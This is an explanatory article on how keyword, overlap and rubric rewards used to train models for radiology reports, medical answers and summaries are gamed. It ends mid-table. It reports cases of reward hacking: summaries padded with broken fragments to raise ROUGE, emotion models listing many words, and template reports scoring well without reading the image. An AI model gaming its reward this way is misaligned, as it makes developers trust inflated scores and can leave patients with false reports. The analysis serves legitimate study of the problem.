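# Keyword and Rubric Rewards for Specialised Text Generation, and How They Are Gamed

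## How an automatic reward trains a model to write specialised text

Language models now draft radiology reports, clinical notes, replies to patients and answers to legal questions. Developers usually train these models in stages, first on a huge body of general text and then on examples of the specialised genre. Many recent systems add a third stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several versions of a text and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

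Training can need millions of these numbers, too many for specialists to supply, so the program measures something easier to measure than quality. It may count expected terms, compare the text with one that a human wrote, or have a second model check the text against a checklist. Each of these methods substitutes for the judgement of a good radiologist or lawyer, and training can raise the score while the quality of the text stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is easy to miss in medicine and law, because text with an inflated score can still read like competent professional prose.

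### Why there is no answer key

A program can mark arithmetic because a problem such as 17 × 23 has only one correct answer, 391. It can also check code by running tests on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these rule-based rewards depend on problems with accessible correct answers. For other problems, developers use learned models that score a response.

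Hospital archives hold a human-written report for each radiology examination, but these reports make a poor answer key. Wording varies between radiologists, as *Anatomy-Guided Radiology Report Generation With Pathology-Aware Regional Prompts* notes, so two correct reports may share few words. Some archived reports are also wrong. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* puts error rates as high as 15% to 20% under heavy workload, while *Automatic Medical Report Generation*, a 2024 review by Guo, Tahir and colleagues, gives 3% to 5%, presumably because the two sources count errors differently. Some of the content is not in the image either. For example, a remark that an effusion has shrunk since last week refers to an earlier scan, which the model may never have received. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) therefore compares generated text with references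 that leave out anything that could not be inferred from the image and the reason for the scan.

Asking experts to judge each text directly does not produce a key either. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research had four radiologists rate machine-written reports and mark their errors. Their overall agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Acceptable answers vary even more in medical advice. A good reply to someone with a headache might ask a question, list warning signs or send the person to hospital, depending on what else they have mentioned.

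### What imitation teaches

The obvious way to train a report writer is to have it imitate the archive. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. For an image I and a reference report with words w₁ to w_T, the quantity that training lowers is

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I),

the model's total surprise at each next word of the reference. Every word weighs the same in that sum. Most words in a report belong to templates ("the heart size is", "no acute"), so a model can bring L down a long way by learning the templates, and missing a fracture adds little to the total. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, describe this outcome: fluent reports that tend to leave out rare but important findings. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft add that imitation also picks up a hospital's house style, and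 that such models often do much worse on reports from other institutions. According to Guo and colleagues, references to earlier scans can even teach a model to invent comparisons with scans that do not exist.

Lu and colleagues' imitation-trained model reached 0.385 on a clinical F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false findings across 14 labels. Reinforcement learning with that F1 as the main part of the reward raised the score to 0.507, and a refinement that gives diagnostic words more weight raised it to 0.516.

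This gain should be partly discounted, because the same classifier extracted the findings for both the reward and the test. The team also froze the language model during imitation and adjusted only the parts that process the image, whereas reinforcement learning changed the whole network. Their own comparison lists an imitation-trained system, SS-ACL, at 0.505, so imitation can score higher than 0.385. This evidence supports a narrower criticism of imitation, which is that its loss cannot distinguish important words from filler as a reward can. *Astra* (2026), which presents a report writer for CT scans, likewise describes imitation as supplying the language of reports and reinforcement learning as improving the diagnoses.

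### The parts of an automatic reward

The *policy* is the language model in training, which assigns a probability π(o | q) to every text o it might write for a prompt q. The *reward function* is the procedure that turns o into a number r. No program can compute the quality people want, so r is a *proxy reward*, an easily computed substitute for that quality.

The crudest proxy is *keyword coverage*, the share of a list of expected terms that appears in the text. If the list is lung, heart, pleura, rib and pneumothorax, a report that contains three of the five terms scores 0.6. *Overlap metrics* instead compare the text with a reference. *WILSON* (2026), a paper on pathology text, defines the common ones. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, in any order. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU-4 matches exact runs of one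 to four adjacent words and penalises a text shorter than the reference.

A *rubric*, usually written for one prompt, is a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the patient to seek emergency care". The *grader* is the model that decides whether a text meets each criterion; some papers call it a judge or a verifier.

Clinicians care about *semantic validity*, which means that the text is true and the case supports it. Keyword coverage and overlap measure whether the right words are present, so they reflect semantic validity only by accident. A grader comes closer because it processes whole sentences in context, but it also makes mistakes.

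### One step of GRPO

Many systems in this field train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward function scores them, and each score matters only relative to the others in the group.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a large pneumothorax, in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and collapsed the lung. The policy writes four reports, and the reward for each depends on how many of the five terms above it includes, with plurals counted as matches.

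| Report | Terms found | Coverage | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lungs clear, heart normal, pleura normal, ribs intact, no pneumothorax." | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| "Lungs clear. Heart normal. Ribs intact." | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Heart and lungs normal, no pneumothorax." | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Large pneumothorax. Call the surgical team." | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.41 |

The mean coverage is 0.6. The four scores differ from it by 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, the squares of these differences average 0.08, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.28. GRPO computes the *advantage* of each answer as

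Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

which gives about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then adjusts the policy so that the words of the first report become more probable and those of the last less probable. The middle two exert no push either way. Every word in a report carries the whole report's advantage, so the false "no" before "pneumothorax" gets the same encouragement as "heart".

Training makes the model less likely to produce the only true report in the group. The arithmetic is all correct, so the fault is entirely in what the reward counts.

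GRPO uses a clipping rule to limit the size of each update. It compares each word's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio has moved a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no benefit. If that fraction is 0.2, raising the probability of a word from the first report brings a benefit only until the word is 1.2 times as probable as before the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, so a trivial difference in reward can cause as strong an update as a serious one. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. Lu and colleagues found such ties in 35.5% of groups when they trained on their full data with a clinical reward.

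The reward has to be automatic because there are too many answers for people to score. DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass through them means scoring about nine million answers.

GRPO's standard objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the imitation-trained model that reinforcement learning started from. For each word, let x be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. A word twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model has a penalty of 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies this by 0.04, which leaves less than 0.01. This is small beside an advantage of 1.41, but it can still matter because the penalty applies to every word of every answer,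 while the advantages within a group always sum to zero.

The penalty keeps the policy near text that a human might have written. It does not make the text more accurate, because it only compares two sets of probabilities and does not use the scan. Some recent recipes, such as the one for mathematics in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave out the penalty.

### One keyword, two opposite findings

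The basic weakness of a keyword reward is that it gives "no pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" the same credit, because both contain the keyword. A patient with the first finding may go home, while a patient with the second may need a chest drain. Since the rewards are equal, training applies no pressure towards the correct phrase. The policy learns to mention pneumothorax, but whether it gets the finding right depends on what it had already learned from imitation.

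Overlap metrics give the phrases different scores but can rank them in the wrong order. If the reference is "no pneumothorax", ROUGE-1 gives "large pneumothorax" 0.5 because one of its two words matches. "No evidence of collapsed lung", which means the same as the reference, gets 0.29. Longer sentences can have the same problem. *X-ray Made Simple* (2024) compares "There is no focal consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax" with "There is a definite focal consolidation, no pneumothorax is appreciated". The two sentences contradict each other about consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or pus, but still score more than 0.6 on the single-word version of BLEU.

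Counting longer runs of words does not reliably help. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) observed that the negating word is often too far from the name of the disease for a four-word window to include both. BERTScore, a newer metric, matches words by learned similarity of meaning, so it would treat "collapsed lung" as similar to "pneumothorax". But it does not measure factual accuracy either, as the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns, and may reward a plausible falsehood.

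A flawed metric of this sort can still be of some use for comparing finished systems. Training against it is a different matter.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities.

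This can happen in several ways, and the fix depends on which one is occurring. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, and each is not hard to find in medical writing.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form and occurs because selecting on a proxy also selects on its noise. Suppose a hospital generates a hundred drafts and keeps the one with the highest keyword coverage. That draft is probably better than average, but its score is also partly due to luck, because it used "cardiomegaly", which was on the list, where an equally accurate draft used "enlarged heart". In the simplest model, the proxy equals quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Quality still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.

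*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range where people observed the link between proxy and goal. Radiologists' reports that name more structures may well be more thorough, but that is no reason to trust a report that names every structure on the list, because no radiologist writes like that.

In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that optimisation does not affect. For example, a radiologist who studies an image for a long time is more likely both to reach the right diagnosis and to record measurements. Rewarding a model for measurements teaches it to include them in its reports but not to study the image more carefully, so it can write "12 mm" about a nodule that is not there.

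*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If a clinic pays its doctors by the completeness of their notes, some will paste in a full normal examination they never did. It is less clear whether a language model in training counts as such a party. It can exploit a keyword list without being one, since trial and error will find high-scoring text without any intention.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. Free text probably falls under the strong form, because a dangerously false report can earn full keyword coverage.

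### When a reward counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under the true reward function and J₂(π) for its average under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, somewhere among the available policies there is a change that the proxy scores as an improvement and that makes things worse.

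Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0 points), although the second plan is worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom causes no such reversal. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes. This condition rarely holds for specialised text, where a keyword list leaves out negation, severity, side of the body and urgency.

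"No pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" get the same score, but the definition requires a reversal. One is easy to construct. For a healthy patient, the keyword "pneumothorax" gives the false statement "large pneumothorax" a score of 1 and the true statement "lungs fully expanded" a score of 0.

The definition is very strict. Language models choose their words at random according to probabilities, and Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Almost every usable proxy is therefore hackable. A developer can conclude from this that hacking could happen on some path through training, but not whether it will.

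Laidlaw and colleagues argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that this standard is too restrictive. They instead start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy, and count it as hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had. For a model that writes reports, this can be tested by checking whether its reports are worse than those of the imitation-trained model. The drawback is that the definition excludes cases where the proxy score rises sharply but quality stays the same. Everyday use of "reward hacking" rightly includes these cases, because a developer who trusts the score will believe the reports have improved.

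### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of how this unfolds in training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained a policy from the GPT-3 family against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

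The team measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. (The drift penalty in GRPO is an estimate of the same kind of divergence.) For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α reflects how fast the text improves early on and β how strongly over-optimisation sets in. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, roughly 2.7 times as far, the whole gain has gone. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

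In these experiments, a drift penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They attributed the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding length after it has stopped helping.

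The models are now old and the prompts were general instructions, so the coefficients don't apply to a radiology system. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiments could not detect any gap between it and real human judgement. The shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A fixed list of words is a much simpler proxy than these, and its curve may not bend as smoothly. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Either way, a developer who watches only the training reward sees steady progress on both sides of the peak, and needs a second measure that training does not optimise to find where the true reward starts to fall.

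## Rewards that count anatomical terms, length and punctuation in medical text

*DobicVLM* (Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes chest X-ray reports and is trained with a reward simple enough to calculate by hand. Physicians also rated the reports without knowing which model had written them, which provides a second measure that training did not optimise. The paper presents the model as a case for transparent, rule-based rewards, but the physicians' ratings support that case only weakly.

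The team started with MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google that accepts images and text. They first trained it to imitate about 1,000 reports from one health facility. They then ran GRPO once over a subset of the same cases, generating six reports per X-ray.

### How the DobicVLM reward adds up

The reward is a weighted sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.30 × headers + 0.30 × terms + 0.35 × overlap + 0.05 × length.

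*Headers* is 1 if a pattern-matching rule finds the headings Indication (the reason for the scan), Comparison (earlier scans), Findings and Impression (the radiologist's conclusion), and 0 otherwise. *Terms* is keyword coverage for a list of anatomical terms, including "cardiac silhouette" (the outline of the heart), "costophrenic angles" (the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs) and "lung fields". Each term counts only once, so repeating it does not raise the score. *Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) caps a similar keyword bonus for the same purpose.

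*Overlap* is the ROUGE-L score between the model's impression and the radiologist's. Adewuyi and colleagues call this component "semantic faithfulness", although it measures only shared words in the same order. *Length* is 1 for reports between 80 and 450 units long and falls slowly outside that range. A report 100 units over the limit scores 0.37 on length, which lowers its total reward by only 0.03.

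Suppose the model writes two reports for the same X-ray. Report A names every structure on the list but has a poor impression. Report B is more accurate and its impression is much closer to the radiologist's, but it names only 60% of the structures.

| Part | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.30 | 1.0 → 0.300 | 1.0 → 0.300 |
| Terms | 0.30 | 1.0 → 0.300 | 0.6 → 0.180 |
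| Overlap | 0.35 | 0.2 → 0.070 | 0.5 → 0.175 |
| Length | 0.05 | 1.0 → 0.050 | 1.0 → 0.050 |
| Total | | **0.720** | **0.705** |

The worse report scores 0.015 higher. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so this small gap still produces large advantages. If three of the six reports score like A and three like B, each A has an advantage of +1 and each B an advantage of −1.

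Any part of the reward on which all six reports score the same cancels out. This probably happens with headers and length most of the time, since the model has already been trained to imitate reports with a consistent format. Which reports training reinforces then depends on the scores for terms and overlap. With a list of ten terms, naming one more structure adds as much to the reward as a 0.086 increase in ROUGE-L.

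No part of the reward depends on whether the Findings section is true. The overlap score covers only the impression, and the term list gives the same credit for sharp and blunted costophrenic angles, although blunting is a common sign of fluid around the lung.

The reward for the impression can be higher for a false statement than for a true one. If the radiologist wrote "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", then "Acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" has a ROUGE-L of 0.86, while "Normal chest" has 0. The false impression therefore receives 0.30 more reward than the true one, as much as a report can get by naming every structure on the list.

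The term list is also sensitive to wording. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" as near-synonyms, but only the longer phrase contains one of DobicVLM's terms. For the study, a language model rewrote radiologists' reports in other common styles, for example by merging separate remarks on the heart and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) into "Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". Radiologists compared 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found a difference that could change treatment in only six. An exact-match list can give such a rewrite more or less credit than the original even when both tell the treating doctor the same thing.

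A model could match report A's score without using the image. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. For chest X-rays, the template was the most common findings section among the normal reports in the training data. On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of hospital X-rays, the template scored 0.208 on ROUGE-L and MedGemma-4B scored 0.155. On the smaller IU-Xray collection, the scores were 0.264 and 0.149.

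These scores are for findings sections, so they do not apply exactly to DobicVLM's impressions. But a template with the right headings, every listed structure and an acceptable length would already score 0.65, and a ROUGE-L of 0.2 on the impression would raise the total to 0.72.

The same template also had fewer clinically significant errors per report than MedGemma-4B (2.53 against 2.80 on MIMIC-CXR, and 0.38 against 0.76 on IU-Xray) because it made almost no false claims of disease. But on MIMIC-CXR it conveyed only 13% of the significant findings in the radiologists' reports, while MedGemma-4B conveyed 34%.

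### What the physicians found

Adewuyi and colleagues tested DobicVLM on 69 cases kept out of training and compared it with the original MedGemma-4B and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google. Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, rated the models' reports on five-point scales against the reports radiologists had written. The team gives the results as acceptance rates but doesn't explain how it converted the ratings into percentages.

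| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma-4B | DobicVLM | Change from MedGemma-4B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | 82.3% | 83.2% | 86.5% | +3.3 |
| Accuracy of impression | 10.7% | 26.3% | 27.2% | +0.9 |
| Completeness | 70.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% | −2.5 |
| Low hallucination | 41.0% | 68.8% | 65.1% | −3.7 |
| Appropriate referral | 36.1% | 48.3% | 30.9% | −17.4 |

(A higher figure for low hallucination means fewer invented findings.)

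DobicVLM trails Gemini on completeness and referral in Adewuyi and colleagues' table, although their results text says it beats Gemini on all metrics. They emphasise impression accuracy, where DobicVLM scores two and a half times as high as Gemini. But it scores only 0.9 points higher than the model it started from, and the physicians still rejected nearly three quarters of its impressions. The team attributes the low rates to strict marking, which failed a report for minor omissions or misjudging severity.

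The sample is too small to support most of these comparisons. There were 276 ratings for 207 reports, so at least two thirds of the reports had only one rater. Each model received about 92 ratings, and 0.9% of 92 is less than one rating.

A rough calculation that treats each rating as an independent yes-or-no vote gives a standard error of 5 to 7 points for each change. Four of the five changes are smaller than one standard error, and the fifth, the fall in referrals, is about two and a half.

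So the results are compatible with the reward having almost no effect on overall quality, or producing a modest gain or modest harm.

### The developers' explanations

Adewuyi and colleagues offer reasons for the disappointing results, and readers can check these reasons against the reward formula even where the changes may be noise.

The DobicVLM paper describes the model's lower completeness relative to Gemini as a deliberate choice to favour accurate reports over exhaustive ones. It says the reward weights discourage reports that "mention all anatomy simply to appear complete". But the formula encourages such reports, because it allots 30% of the reward to mentioning anatomy and subtracts nothing for mentioning too much. A report that leaves out four of ten listed structures loses 0.12. If the weights had worked as written, completeness should have gone up.

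The term list may have had little left to improve. Jeong and colleagues found that MedGemma-4B already tends to list structures one by one. On a public collection of X-rays, it used the merged term "cardiomediastinal" in 0.7% of its reports, against 59.6% for MedVersa, a terser model. If all six reports in a group name the same structures, the term list has no effect on training.

Alternatively, term coverage may have risen but left the physicians unimpressed, because a report can mention the lung fields without describing the nodule in them. Adewuyi and colleagues do not report coverage before and after training, which would have shown whether it rose.

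It looks less likely that the model collapsed into writing a stock report of normal findings. The physicians' ratings for completeness and hallucination both fell, and such a report would probably have scored higher on both because it would name every structure and invent very little.

The team attributes the increase in hallucination to exploration during reinforcement learning. They suggest that GRPO favoured "creative phrasings for semantic rewards" over the more conservative patterns of supervised training, and they raise the possibility of reward hacking. The suggestion about creative phrasing does not fit the reward, because ROUGE-L favours the radiologist's own wording and an original phrase will usually score lower than a conventional one.

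It is still reasonable to suspect reward hacking, because the reward never checks whether the Findings section is true. The header rule may add to the problem, since it requires sections on the reason for the scan and on earlier scans, and an X-ray shows neither. Unless the prompt supplies this information, the model has to leave those sections empty or invent their contents, and the rule gives both the same score.

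The explanation for referrals is the most convincing of the three. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that the overlap score focuses training on the impression at the expense of separate recommendations. The arithmetic supports this, and the effect could be strong.

If the radiologist's impression is "Right lower lobe pneumonia", a model that writes exactly this has a ROUGE-L of 1. If it adds "Repeat radiograph in six weeks", the score drops to 0.62, because five of its nine words have no match. This sensible advice lowers the total reward by 0.13, nearly half the value of the whole term list.

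Adding a referral to the impression lowers a model's reward unless the radiologist's impression contains the same advice, in which case it raises the reward. The effect therefore depends on how the facility writes its reports. According to *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, more than 10% of radiology reports recommend further imaging, but listing recommendations in the impression is not standard practice, so a model would lose reward in most cases by adding a referral there.

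The team also cites the length limit as a reason for fewer referrals. The limit probably matters much less, since length carries only 5% of the weight and up to 450 units are allowed.

### The missing comparison

All these explanations assume that the reward caused the changes, which the study cannot establish. DobicVLM differs from MedGemma-4B in having gone through both imitation and GRPO, and the physicians never rated a model that had gone through imitation alone.

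Imitation alone could account for most of the pattern. A model that imitates 1,000 radiologists' reports should improve its terminology and pick up the facility's house style. If radiologists there seldom recommend follow-up, the model will seldom recommend it either, with or without a reward.

The imitation stage may also have introduced errors. The team flipped training images at random, with a probability of 0.3, to add variety. If these were left-to-right flips, the model saw hearts on the wrong side of the chest paired with unchanged reports, which could easily have taught it to confuse left and right.

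Adewuyi and colleagues nevertheless write that GRPO enforced structure and anatomical coverage better than supervised training alone. To support this, they needed to compare the GRPO model with the supervised model. That would have required no further training, because GRPO started from the supervised model, but it would have taken more of the physicians' time, which they describe as the main constraint on the size of their study.

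In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), two radiologists reviewed only 50 reports, comparing shuffled outputs from a supervised model and from the same model after GRPO. One radiologist preferred the GRPO version in 30 cases and the supervised version in 17, and had no preference in 3. The other preferred the GRPO version in 18 cases and the supervised version in 11, and had no preference in 21.

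Those models explained which diseases a report described and did not write reports from images, so the result does not carry over to DobicVLM. Unlike DobicVLM's evaluation, however, it isolates the contribution of GRPO. The gap between 3 and 21 undecided cases also suggests that relying on one rater per report is risky.

### Fifty different words and a full stop

DobicVLM's reward at least compares one section with a radiologist's text. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) used no reference texts. They wanted a small model to give longer and better organised answers to medical questions, without paying people to label good and bad ones. "Self-rewarded" here means that a fixed formula, rather than the model itself, scores the answers.

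For an answer with n words, of which v are different, the reward is

f = min(n/50, 1) + v/n + 0.3 if there is sentence-ending punctuation − 0.3 if n is below 5,

with a floor of 0.01. The opening term rewards length up to 50 words, and v/n rewards a varied vocabulary.

Any fifty different words followed by a full stop score 1 for length, 1 for variety and 0.3 for punctuation, which adds up to 2.3, the highest total the formula allows. The words can be in any order and need not relate to medicine.

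A real answer usually scores lower, because useful prose repeats words such as "the", "you" and "pain". A careful 150-word answer with 90 different words scores 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.9. Replacing "go to hospital now" with "stay at home now" would not normally change that score.

The length term stops growing at 50 words, and the share of different words tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the formula does not favour long explanations as such either. A model that optimised this reward perfectly would write about 50 words without repeating any.

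Mishra and colleagues give the range of the reward as approximately 0.01 to 1.3, one point below the maximum of their formula. Even a short sentence can exceed 1.3. "Take two aspirin and rest." has five words, all different, and scores 0.1 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.4.

The reported training rewards are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Early in training, the average reward for each batch of four answers varied between 0.01 and about 0.5. Later it was mostly between 0.45 and 0.55, with occasional spikes to 1.0.

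But under the printed formula, only an empty answer can score the minimum of 0.01. The lowest score for a non-empty answer is 0.03, for a single word repeated four times without punctuation. Ordinary answers should score well above 1. The average length and vocabulary that the team later measured would give a reward of roughly 1.40 before training and 1.85 after it.

The program may have used a different formula from the one in the paper, or many of the training answers may have been empty. If a full answer scored about 2 and an empty one scored 0, a batch of four would average about 0.5 with one full answer and 1.0 with two, which matches the reported levels. In that case, the model partly learned just to write something instead of leaving the answer empty. This is a guess, but the discrepancy is large enough that the training curve is poor evidence of better explanations.

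### Testing a reward with its own ingredients

Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model with about 7 billion parameters, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with an additional trained component instead of a group average. They took prompts from a set of 2,000 medical prompts and chose the version from step 150 for evaluation. At four prompts per step, that version had learned from about 600 scored answers.

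They then compared it with the original model on 100 held-out prompts. The average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and the share of distinct words rose from 0.42 to 0.55.

Length and vocabulary are the two largest terms of the reward, so these improvements show mainly that training increased what was rewarded. The sentence count is slightly more independent of the reward, because the punctuation bonus is the same for one full stop as for ten. But longer answers tend to contain more sentences. At the original model's average of about 16 tokens per sentence, an answer of 62.8 tokens would have 3.9 sentences, so length alone accounts for around 70% of the increase.

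An evaluation like this is almost certain to give good results. DobicVLM's evaluation would probably have done so too if its developers had reported only headers, term coverage and ROUGE-L. The fall in referrals was detected because the physicians rated something the reward had left out.

Mishra and colleagues also read and compared one answer from each model to each of five questions. The benefits look more substantial in this comparison. Asked about a headache that had been getting worse for three days, the original model gave brief reassurance, suggested over-the-counter painkillers and mentioned few warning signs. The trained model separated harmless symptoms from dangerous ones and advised urgent care for sudden severe pain or neurological problems. Asked about chest pain after exercise, it listed several possible causes and stressed the need for emergency evaluation if there are classic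 signs of a heart problem.

These are real improvements for a patient, and the length reward plausibly explains them. An answer of 34 tokens has hardly any room for warning signs, so rewarding more words at that length also indirectly rewards more useful content. This would not hold for a model that already writes 300-word answers, because it would get no further credit for length and the formula would mostly push it to avoid repeating words.

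Five questions are too few to establish how often the extra text helps, and nobody compared the answers blind. Mishra and colleagues report no obvious loss of accuracy in these examples, and their abstract describes the medical content as preserved, but they did not measure accuracy on a larger set. They acknowledge that their reward does not measure medical correctness, so a long, varied and wrong answer could score highly. They suggest that the original model's medical knowledge kept the answers sound in this experiment, and leave tests on medical exam questions and studies with clinicians to future work.

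## Listing more words to gain more matches, and the penalties tried against it

Mishra and colleagues' formula rewarded any fifty different words. A reward that compares the text with a reference gives credit only for words that the reference also contains. The model can't see the reference as it writes, but it can still gain by adding words that might be in it. Several teams have seen models learn to do this, and have tried length penalties, caps and stricter counting to stop it.

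### Summaries that end in fragments

In an early case, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a model to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For a sample of 100 articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

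| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

(ROUGE scores here run from 0 to 100.)

The model trained on the reward alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst ratings. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences at the end of a summary. One summary of a motor-racing story ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps", followed by the words "In" and "And". That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same story.

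A short calculation explains why fragments can pay. The ROUGE scores in this study are F1 scores, which balance precision (the share of the summary's words that match) against recall (the share of the reference's words that the summary covers). If m words match, the summary has p words and the reference has r, then

F1 = 2m / (p + r).

Adding one word with probability q of matching changes the expected score to 2(m + q) / (p + r + 1), which is an improvement whenever q is greater than F1/2. At a score of 0.5, an extra word therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of matching.

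By a hand count, five of the 14 words in the racing summary's broken ending match words in the reference that the summary had not yet used: "Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "races" and "and". That is 36%, so the ending raised the score even though it makes no sense. ROUGE-L also requires the matches to be in the right order, but the trade-off is the same, with q as the chance of extending the shared sequence.

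The calculation also fits what happened when Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, as the reward. Summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. ROUGE-2 scores were only about 15 out of 100, so adding a word pair with even an 8% chance of matching would raise the expected score.

To repair this, they trained on a weighted sum of the reward and the imitation loss. This brought readability back to slightly above the imitation model's, but kept only 1.4 of the 3.6 points gained on ROUGE-L. On New York Times articles, the mixture kept nearly all of the gain, but nobody rated those summaries. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the reward-only model out of its comparison because that model's readability was poor.

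### Emotion words and free synonyms

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model that names the emotions of a person in a short video clip, with no restriction on which words it uses. A second version of the work, *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), adds repeated runs.

The reward merges similar words before comparing them, so that "happy" and "joyful" count as the same answer. It reduces each word to its base form and replaces synonyms with a single word. It then groups related words using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around a few core ones. Finally, it removes duplicates and computes F1 between the model's and the reference's groups, averaged over five wheels.

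After GRPO training on 1,000 clips, the model answered with long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms do not affect the score, while each additional word is another chance to match. They are right about synonyms, but other words can lower the score. For example, suppose there is one wheel and the reference is "angry, sad".

| Answer | Groups after merging | F1 |
|---|---|---|
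| angry | anger | 0.67 |
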